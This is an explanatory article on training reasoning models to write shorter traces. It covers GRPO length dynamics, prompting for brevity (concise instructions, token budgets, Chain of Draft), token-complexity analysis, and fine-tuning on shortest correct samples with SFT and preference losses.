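# Fine-tuning reasoning models on their own shortest correct solutions

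## Why reasoning models write more than they need, and how shortening is measured

Shortest-correct fine-tuning trains a language model to write less on problems it can already solve. Researchers have the model attempt each problem several times, keep the shortest attempt that reaches the right answer, and fine-tune the model on those attempts. They use the method on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model.

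A trace is the text a reasoning model writes in one attempt at a problem. Researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model produces tokens one at a time, so a trace twice as long takes roughly twice the time and money. Overthinking means using many more tokens than the answer needed, with little or no gain in accuracy. Researchers were measuring it within four months of o1's release.

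### How a reward for the right answer leads to long traces

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case, because DeepSeek-AI published both the model and an account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a trace if its final answer is correct. For a maths problem, a program compares the answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. A further reward checks that the reasoning is between the right markers, but no part of the system judges the reasoning itself.

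The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works on groups of attempts. For each problem the model writes 16 traces, and each trace gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The update then makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and traces with a negative one less probable. If 12 of the 16 traces are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every wrong trace then gets an advantage of about −1.73, and every correct one gets about +0.58, whether it is 2,000 tokens long or 12,000. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't train the model to write less on easy problems, where it could do so most safely.

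On hard problems, the reward indirectly favours longer traces, because they leave room to check a result or drop a bad approach and try another, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. As R1-Zero trained, its traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. The reward does not restrict checking and retrying to the problems where they help.

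Some of the growth in length may come from how the training update is calculated. The version of GRPO in *DLER* (2025) divides each trace's contribution by its length in tokens, so each token in a wrong trace of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong trace of 1,000. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes this as a bias that dilutes the penalty for long wrong traces, and says a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects it. The measured effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 easy problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. This is weak evidence, because 100 easy problems yield few wrong answers. The bias can't explain long correct traces, because the same division rewards each token more in short correct traces than in long ones.

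Rewarding only the answer doesn't always lengthen traces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank them almost to nothing, since the model could earn the reward with a terse answer and no reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which length first rose during training and later fell. Under such a reward, length seems to move in whichever direction produces correct answers on the training problems. Developers who want the reward to discourage length have to add a term for it, usually a penalty $L_i$ on top of the correctness reward $R_i$, for a total of $R_i + L_i$. Shortest-correct fine-tuning leaves the original reward unchanged and is applied to the finished model.

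The finished model adjusts its length to the problem, though imperfectly. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The peer-reviewed version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), still lists overthinking on simpler questions as a limitation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) prints a trace in which a model trained with plain GRPO repeats the same computations and repeatedly expresses doubt about its work. A model trained with a reward that discourages length solves the same problem with almost none of this repetition or doubt.

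### Sampling, filtering and imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem can differ from an early token onward and end up with different methods, lengths and sometimes answers. Shortest-correct fine-tuning relies on this variation. The model already writes some short correct solutions, so the researchers only have to find them.

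These methods find short correct solutions by rejection sampling, which means generating several solutions and keeping those that pass a check. Training a model on its own checked reasoning goes back at least to STaR (2022). In that paper, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the cases that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. When the model got an answer wrong, they showed it the correct one and had it write reasoning that led to it.

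DeepSeek-AI also used rejection sampling, but not to shorten traces. For each problem, it sampled several traces from a partly trained R1 and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. It discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, but a trace could still be long overall. The maths examples in the resulting dataset average 6,094 tokens. Shortest-correct fine-tuning adds a step that sorts the correct traces by length.

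Checking that solutions are correct matters as much as sorting them by length. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) used the length of the shortest correct sample as a target for reinforcement learning. Two further runs used the length of the shortest sample even when its answer was wrong, and both collapsed within 100 steps.

Once researchers have their examples, they train on them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a problem $x$ and an example trace $y$ of $T$ tokens, training lowers the loss

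$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the problem and everything before that token. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with 0.99 adds only 0.01, so training changes the model most where the example departs from its habits. The formula has no term for length. The model writes less afterwards because the examples are short: where it would have gone on to "Wait", the example has the marker that closes the reasoning, and training makes that marker more probable at that point.

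### The models in most of the experiments

Few research groups can afford to experiment on the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so many use the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion. DeepSeek-AI made these by fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, including the 600,000 filtered traces. It used only SFT, without reinforcement learning. The Distill models write long traces because they imitate a model that learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

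Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Distill models are among the most common choices in work on shorter reasoning, along with QwQ, a Qwen model that, unlike them, went through reinforcement learning. They also cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when told to skip the reasoning and answer at once, while models trained by SFT consistently complied. A habit learned by imitation may also be easier to remove by imitation. A reduction in length measured on a Distill model is therefore weaker evidence about models trained by reinforcement learning than a reduction measured on such a model directly.

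### Accuracy, tokens and what an average can hide

Papers on shortening report at least accuracy and the average number of tokens per attempt. Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer, often averaged over several attempts per problem. The token ratio is the number of tokens used after the change divided by the number used before it, so 0.66 means 34% fewer tokens. Some papers invert this ratio and call it a speed-up. The accuracy loss is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

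A third measure, pass@N, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of N tries. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems in an average single try and 90.0% in at least one of 64. A problem that a model solves one time in ten adds little to accuracy, but the model has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries. Comparing accuracy and pass@N before and after shortening helps to tell whether the model can no longer solve a problem or just solves it less often.

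Four benchmarks come up again and again:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year, far harder than most of MATH-500, each with a whole number as its answer.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most papers use a subset called Diamond.

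The AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem and tries each one once, its score has a standard error of about 9 points, so small differences on a single run mean very little.

The generation limit, the number of tokens after which the system cuts the model off, can also distort the comparison. Yi and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens. On their AIME problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 36.7% with an average of 11,382 tokens before their training, and 53.3% with 5,288 tokens after it, a token ratio of 0.46. But DeepSeek-AI reports 55.5% for the original model on the 2024 AIME. The original model's average in Yi and colleagues' test was so close to the limit that some of its traces were probably cut off before reaching an answer. If so, part of the apparent gain in accuracy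 came from fitting under the limit, and would shrink with a higher one.

Averages over easy and hard problems cause a different trouble. Imagine a test with 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones:

| | Easy (80) | Hard (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Solved after | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Average tokens before | 2,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Average tokens after | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

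The last column shows that the model uses half as many tokens and loses one point of accuracy. The drop is small because the model solves two more easy problems, which offsets most of the loss of three of the ten hard problems it used to solve. The hard problems also accounted for 60% of the original tokens, so a method that aims for the largest savings will shorten their solutions the most, even though shortening is riskiest there.

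Real results show a similar split. *DeepSeek-R1* reports accuracy by difficulty for R1-Zero and the final R1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. From R1-Zero to R1, accuracy rose from 98% to 100% on easy problems, from 59% to 83% on medium ones, and from 17% to 34% on hard ones. A test made up mostly of easy problems would have missed nearly all of that improvement, and it would also miss a loss of the same size.

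A single score that combines accuracy and tokens can favor a much less accurate model. Zhu and Li list several such scores, the simplest of which divides accuracy by tokens. A model with 80% accuracy at 10,000 tokens scores 8 points per thousand tokens. A model with 41% accuracy at 5,000 tokens scores 8.2, although it solves only about half as many problems. The AIME results of Yi and colleagues include a real example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that doesn't write long reasoning, solved 16.7% of the problems with 1,172 tokens, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 36.7% with 11,382. The ordinary model scores 14.2 points per thousand tokens and the reasoning model 3.2.

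Another score on the list squares the accuracy before dividing, which gives correctness more weight, but the ordinary model still scores about twice as high. Yi and colleagues use a score with a much larger penalty for lost accuracy. It adds the relative saving in tokens and, where accuracy falls, subtracts five times the relative loss. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 68.3% to 63.1% but still had a positive score of 0.37, because its tokens fell from 2,126 to 535. The score alone doesn't show the 5.2-point drop, so someone who needs that accuracy has to look at the loss in accuracy alongside the token ratio of 0.25.

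## Prompting for brevity with instructions, token budgets and drafts (2024 to early 2025)

The simplest way to get a shorter answer from a language model is to ask for one. This requires no training and works even on models available only through a company's interface. Researchers tried many such requests in 2024 and early 2025, mostly on ordinary chat models. These models wrote a few hundred tokens per problem, not thousands, and often wrote out their reasoning because the user told them to "think step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Newer models have long since surpassed the scores in these tests, but the tests remain an early record of how brevity affects accuracy and provide a baseline for fine-tuning to beat.

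### Asking for concise reasoning

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, added "Be concise" to a standard chain-of-thought prompt and replaced its worked example with a terser one. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten exams, and had the models answer every question ten times.

Responses used 47.6% fewer tokens for GPT-3.5 and 49.8% fewer for GPT-4. Average accuracy fell by 2.95% for GPT-3.5 and rose by 0.25% for GPT-4, and neither change was statistically significant. But GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69% on the two mathematics exams. Most of that loss doesn't show in the average because brevity did no measurable harm on the other eight exams. GPT-4 had no significant loss in mathematics, but its median accuracy over the whole test was 100%, so many of the questions were too easy for it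 to reveal much about the effect of brevity.

Since Renze and Guven changed the instruction and the example together, their results can't show which of the two shortened the answers.

Halving GPT-4's output cut the total cost by only 23%, because companies charge for the tokens in the prompt as well as those in the response, and every question came with instructions and a worked example. The cost of the output fell from $10.53 to $5.29 per 1,000 problems, but the input still cost $15.29. Input is a smaller share of the cost for a reasoning model, whose output is many times longer.

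### Word limits

A prompt can set a specific word limit instead of just including the instruction "be concise". In *Concise Thoughts*, Nayab, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) added "and limit the length of the answer to 30 words" to the usual request for step-by-step reasoning. They tried limits from 15 to 100 words on two open models, Llama2-70b and Falcon-40b. One of their examples asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. Without a limit, the model took 67 words and 17.6 seconds to reach the answer, 8. With a limit of 45 words, it took 34 words and 11.7 seconds.

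They reported generation time instead of tokens. Their results on GSM8K were:

| Limit | Llama2-70b accuracy | Llama2-70b seconds | Falcon-40b accuracy | Falcon-40b seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 30.1 | 31.5% | 19.1 |
| 100 words | 41.8% | 23.9 | 27.8% | 15.4 |
| 60 words | 39.8% | 21.6 | 27.4% | 14.9 |
| 45 words | 38.6% | 21.4 | 28.2% | 14.5 |
| 30 words | 37.1% | 19.8 | 27.6% | 13.2 |
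| 15 words | 31.8% | 17.7 | 27.1% | 12.1 |

Llama2-70b got faster and more accurate with every limit except the tightest. Falcon-40b's accuracy fell three to four points with any limit. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, most limits raised Falcon's accuracy. Nayab and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized model can't both reason well and keep to the limit on the harder GSM8K problems.

The gain for Llama2-70b is less impressive than it looks, because step-by-step reasoning barely helped that model even without a limit. It solved 35.0% of the problems when it wasn't asked to reason. Some of the text the limits removed was repetition. On GSM8K, the model's answers had about as many steps with a limit as without one, but their sentences overlapped 13% to 25% less on a measure of matching text.

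The models often exceeded the word limits. Nayab and colleagues report a score that counts an answer only if it is correct and no longer than a chosen number of words. Told to use at most 15 words, Llama2-70b solved 31.8% of the GSM8K problems, but only 12.7% in 40 words or fewer. So about 60% of its correct answers were more than two and a half times as long as the limit. The 100-word limit worked much better, with about 93% of the correct answers staying within it.

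*From Long to Short* (2025) reported a similar result for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It prompted the model with limits on the number of reasoning steps and sampled 16 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Stricter limits shifted the whole distribution of lengths down, but the effect was uneven and left a long tail of much longer solutions. The model also tended to prioritize length over correctness.

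### A token budget for each problem

A token budget is a length target stated in the prompt. A single budget for a whole test is too loose for some problems and too tight for others. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han and colleagues, December 2024) proposed setting a budget for each problem, a method called TALE. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) gives the TALE prompt as "Let's think step by step and use less than" a given number of tokens.

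The difficulty is choosing the token budget. Han and colleagues lowered the budget for a problem as long as the model still answered correctly and used fewer tokens. This search takes several attempts and a known correct answer, so it can't be used on new questions. For those, they had the model "estimate the minimum number of tokens required" and then put its estimate into the prompt for the real attempt. According to Zhu and Li, the models Han and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

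The search has to stop above zero because lowering the budget too far can save no tokens. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) summarize the finding that a model given an impractically small budget often writes far more tokens than the budget allows. They also object that estimating the budget requires an extra call to the model, which adds delay, and assumes the model can judge in advance how hard a problem will be.

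*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) tested generation limits, which cut the model off at a set length. The model can then get a problem right only if it answers before the cutoff. A budget stated in the prompt always lets the model finish, but the model can exceed it, so a developer who needs a firm ceiling on cost can't get one from the prompt alone.

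### Chain of Draft

Xu and colleagues at Zoom limited the length of each reasoning step instead of the whole answer. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but with only "a minimum draft for each thinking step, with 5 words at most". It didn't limit the number of steps, so a harder problem could still get a longer solution. Nothing enforced the five-word limit. The prompt also included worked examples the researchers had written by hand in this style.

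In one example, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. An ordinary chain-of-thought answer restates the story, explains that the problem requires subtraction, sets up the calculation in words and carries it out. The draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

On GSM8K, this cut GPT-4o's average output from 205 tokens to 44 and its average response time from 4.2 seconds to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output and accuracy fell by almost the same amounts. Because both models had been making few mistakes, the loss of about four points roughly doubled the share of problems they got wrong.

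Drafts did better on other tasks. Both models answered every question correctly in a puzzle about a repeatedly flipped coin, with or without drafts, and both became more accurate with drafts when judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The paper's best-known figure, that drafts can use as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens, comes from Claude on this sports task, where its output fell from 189 tokens to 14. GPT-4o, which was much less wordy to begin with, only went from 29 to 15 on the same questions, so the 7.6% figure reflects Claude's earlier verbosity as much as the method.

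The worked examples turned out to be essential. Without them, accuracy fell much further, and the savings were also somewhat smaller. Models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer lost a lot of accuracy as well. All of these results are on GSM8K:

| Model and setting | Step by step | Draft | Token ratio | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens | 0.21 | 4.3 |
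| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 94.8%, 278 tokens | 84.4%, 76 tokens | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 90.4%, 249 tokens | 65.5%, 74 tokens | 0.30 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.5%, 141 tokens | 24.2%, 75 tokens | 0.53 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.1%, 236 tokens | 43.1%, 41 tokens | 0.17 | 16.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 70.7%, 195 tokens | 52.5%, 98 tokens | 0.50 | 18.2 |
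| Zoom's own 2.3B model | 77.7%, 129 tokens | 50.9%, 56 tokens | 0.43 | 26.8 |

Without examples, Claude solved 61.9% of the problems when it gave only the answer, using about 5 tokens. Writing short drafts first raised that by only 3.6 points and used 74 tokens.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models see few such drafts in training and so need examples to learn what a useful one looks like. They expect that fine-tuning small models on drafts would recover much of the lost accuracy, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a model can fail at brief reasoning because it has had little practice, which training could fix but an instruction can't.

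### One curve for many prompts

By early 2025 there were many ways to ask for brevity and little evidence about which was best. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B. Some prompts changed the style of the reasoning, by asking for bullet points, bad grammar or Chinese. Others set limits on words, letters, tokens or steps. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark:

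| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 9 | 41.8% |
| Only use bullet points | 185 | 75.0% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 221 | 79.4% |
| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 275 | 74.2% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% |
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% |

Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length for all 31 prompts, and nearly all the points fell close to a single curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its style. If so, cleverer wording would help little, because a new prompt will mostly move the model to another point on the same curve.

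That seems broadly right for the strongest models they tested, but the table shows some scatter. Asking GPT-4o for bad grammar gave better accuracy than asking for Chinese, with 137 fewer tokens. Some of this is noise, since a score near 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The curve is also nearly flat from about 200 tokens upward, so almost any set of prompts would appear to fit it there. Lee and colleagues found that more prompts fell below the curve with weaker models and harder questions. On the MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% with bullet points and 194 tokens, but 63.4% with numbers alone and 304 tokens.

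The flat stretch is useful to anyone paying for tokens, because GPT-4o could use two thirds fewer tokens on these questions and lose about two points of accuracy.

### The minimum number of tokens

Lee and colleagues explain the curve by what happens on individual problems. For one question from MATH-500, they looked at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers under all 31 prompts. With two exceptions, the answers longer than about 53 tokens were correct and the shorter ones were wrong, whatever their style. They call this cut-off the token complexity of the problem. In symbols, if the model writes $t$ tokens on problem $i$, and the problem's minimum is $\tau_i$, then

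$$\text{correct}_i(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \ge \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{if } t < \tau_i \end{cases}$$

The minimum belongs to a problem and a model together, so a better model can have a lower one for the same problem.

To see how this produces a curve, take four problems with minimums of 30, 60, 150 and 400 tokens:

| Tokens spent on the four problems | Average tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
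| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 150, 150, 150, 150 | 150 | 3 |
| 400, 400, 400, 400 | 400 | 4 |
| 30, 60, 150, 0 | 60 | 3 |
| 30, 60, 150, 400 | 160 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the model writes the same amount on every problem. Each further problem it solves takes more additional tokens than the one before, because all four problems get the extra tokens and only one needs them, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. In the last two rows, the model either uses the minimum number of tokens a problem needs or gives up on it. It then solves three problems with the tokens that uniform lengths require for two, or all four with 60% fewer tokens than in the third row.

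Lee and colleagues estimated a minimum length for every question by choosing the cut-off that best separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Across models and benchmarks, these cut-offs classified about 90% to 97% of the answers correctly. These figures overstate the evidence for a sharp threshold, because Lee and colleagues tested each cut-off on the same answers they had used to choose it. Also, if a model always or never solves a question, a cut-off at one extreme will fit perfectly even if length has no effect. Many questions in GSM8K are of this kind, since GPT-4o solved more than 90% of them with nearly every style of reasoning. The estimates are most informative for questions that a model solves with some prompts and fails with others.

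With the estimates in hand, Lee and colleagues could calculate the fewest tokens a model would need if it spent exactly the minimum on every problem it could solve, and none on the rest. For $n$ problems, the average is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\ \tau_i < \infty} \tau_i$$

where an infinite minimum stands for a problem the model can't solve at any length. On MATH-500, GPT-4o used 635 tokens with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 505 when told to be concise. The calculated minimum was 172. On GSM8K the figures were 266, 190 and 24. The last number is so low because GPT-4o could already solve 70% of those problems when told to give only the final answer.

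Lee and colleagues say that no prompt is likely to reach these minimums, because the model would have to predict how many tokens each problem needs before solving it. Models can do this to some extent. GPT-4o wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones under every prompt, including those with a fixed limit. But asking it for an explicit estimate didn't improve on that. The version of TALE in which the model estimates its own budget used more tokens than the prompt asking for bad grammar and was slightly less accurate. Its response lengths also followed the estimated minimums no more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.54.

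They got much closer to the minimum by checking answers. They first asked for the final answer alone, then asked again with step-by-step reasoning only if it was wrong. This requires a perfect checker, which exists for training problems with known answers but rarely for a user's new question.

### From prompting to fine-tuning

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on solutions written under the budgets that their search had found, so that it would write solutions of that length without a budget in the prompt. The search could be slow and could use the known correct answers, because it only had to run once, before training. Afterward, a user would need neither the extra call to estimate a budget nor the extra instructions.

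This is close to shortest-correct fine-tuning, except that Han and colleagues asked for short solutions with a budget instead of picking them out of ordinary samples. Asking can produce solutions shorter than any the model would normally write, and researchers later returned to it, in one case by putting several questions in a single prompt. But the model may write badly in an unfamiliar style, as Claude did with drafts when it had no examples, whereas short solutions picked from ordinary samples are already in the model's own style.

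Sampling also removes the need to guess a token budget. If a model solves a problem in 900, 1,400 and 3,000 tokens, its minimum for that problem is at most 900. The shortest correct sample may still be much longer than the true minimum, but its length varies with the problem.

Lee and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could beat their curve for prompts. They also tested only chat models, and only on mathematics. Reasoning models could behave differently, and they have far more to cut. Shortening a chat model's response from 585 tokens to 189 saves about 400 tokens, which is only about 4% of a 9,000-token response from a reasoning model.

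## The first self-training experiments on an o1-like model (December 2024)

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a reasoning model's output is repetition, then trained the model to repeat itself less. The team, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released the work in December 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. They trained QwQ-32B-Preview, which Qwen had released in November 2024. Like o1, it reasons at length, but Qwen published its parameters, so outsiders can fine-tune it.

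### Thirteen solutions to "2 plus 3"

When Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3, it wrote 901 tokens. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, then worked it out 12 more times. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 936 tokens containing 11 solutions. It counted apples, fingers and steps along a number line, added the numbers in reverse order, and checked whether 2 oranges and 3 bananas make 5 fruits.

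A solution here means a part of the trace that arrives at an answer, so one trace can contain many. Later solutions seldom corrected earlier mistakes, so they rarely justified the extra tokens. When the model got the right answer, its first solution was already correct over 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues reported a figure of more than 85% on their 2025 poster.

The model still solves some problems only because it keeps going after its first solution. If 8% of its correct answers come from a later solution and it scores 93% on a test, always stopping after the first solution could lower its score by about 7 points.

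A later solution could also be useful if it reached the answer by a different method, which checks the answer better than repeating the same steps. Chen and colleagues found that the second solution introduced a new strategy only about half the time, and further solutions did so less often. They had GPT-4o group the solutions to each problem by approach, and it could count a solution as different if its intermediate steps varied significantly or if it was much simpler than the others. With stricter rules, it would probably have found less variety.

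### Outcome and process efficiency

They turned these two observations into two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a trace that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over $N$ problems:

$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the trace for problem $i$, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if at least one solution in the trace is correct and 0 otherwise. For "2 plus 3", QwQ-32B-Preview's outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

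Process efficiency is the share of the trace that belongs to solutions with a new strategy:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{m} d_i^m \, T_i^m$$

where $T_i^m$ is the length of the $m$-th solution, and $d_i^m$ is 1 if its strategy is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one.

Suppose a trace contains three correct solutions of 600, 300 and 100 tokens, and the second repeats the first's method while the third uses a different one. Outcome efficiency is 60%, because the first correct answer comes after 600 of the 1,000 tokens. Process efficiency is 70%, because only the 700 tokens in the first and third solutions count. If the first solution had been wrong and the second right, outcome efficiency would be 90%, so the measure doesn't penalize a model for correcting itself. It does count every check after a correct answer as waste, even though the model has no guarantee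 that the answer is correct when it starts checking.

Others adopted both measures, and the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) includes them among its metrics.

Outcome efficiency is easy to misread because a trace with no correct solution scores zero. For a model that writes only one solution per problem, it simply equals accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model of this kind, scores 23.3% on both for the 2024 AIME problems. QwQ-32B-Preview has a higher outcome efficiency there, 38.4%, even though it repeats itself and the ordinary model doesn't. Dividing by accuracy roughly removes this effect. What remains is the share of a successful trace that the model had written by its first correct answer:

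| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average tokens | Outcome efficiency | Efficiency ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 43% |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 773 | 50.7% | 53% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% | 56% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 3,228 | 51.4% | 86% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 9,481 | 38.4% | 82% |

ASDIV is a set of elementary-school word problems. The last column is approximate, partly because a trace can contain a correct solution and still end with a wrong answer.

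On ASDIV, more than half of a successful trace comes after the first correct answer, compared with less than a fifth on AIME. Chen and colleagues also conclude that overthinking is worse on simple questions, but they base this on the number of solutions per 1,000 tokens. That number would be higher on easy questions even if the model wrote the same number of solutions for every question, because solutions to easy questions are shorter. It falls from 4.7 on ASDIV to 0.3 on AIME, while the number of solutions per trace falls only from 3.5 to 2.6.

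Newer models still overthink. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports tests of six models on four groups of benchmarks, checking what each model would answer at successive points in its reasoning. By its measure, 41.1% to 74.4% of the reasoning was redundant. Accuracy at the end of a trace was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower than at the best point along the way. This gap is probably overstated, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. Redundancy also varied substantially between a model's traces for the same question.

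### Examples for imitation and pairs for comparison

Chen and colleagues took their training problems from PRM12K, a set of 12,000 mathematics problems from the same collection as MATH-500. They sampled ten traces per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and discarded those with wrong answers. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the shortest remaining trace for each problem.

The other experiments used preference pairs, in which one solution to a problem is marked as preferred and another as rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one. In these experiments, the shortest correct solution was preferred and the longest correct solution was rejected.

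They had first considered using the model's greedy output as the rejected trace, because they tested the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. But the longest sample worked better in preliminary runs, possibly because it gave a clearer contrast. Later researchers tried many other ways to choose the pair.

### The preference losses and the effect of length

The best-known preference loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For a problem $x$, a preferred trace $y_w$ and a rejected trace $y_l$, the loss is

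$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a trace has become since training began. At the start both are zero, and the loss is 0.69. It falls toward zero as the preferred trace gains on the rejected one.

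DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred trace becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more. A variant called RPO counteracts this by adding a term for the probability of the preferred trace itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The added term is the SFT loss with a weight of $\alpha$, so RPO combines imitation with comparison.

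Length matters in both losses because the log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the preferred trace has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 2,000, and training raises the log-probability ratio of the first by 0.01 per token and lowers that of the second by 0.01 per token. The ratios then shift by 5 and −20, which puts a gap of 25 between them, four fifths of it from the long trace. With $\beta = 0.1$, this small change per token lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.08, after which further training on the pair changes the model little.

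Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a trace and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred trace should lead. A shift of 0.01 per token now has the same effect at any length.

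The averaging is necessary without a reference model. If both traces in the example had an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, their sums would be −150 and −600. A loss based on the sums would already score the short trace much higher, so training on the pair would barely change the model.

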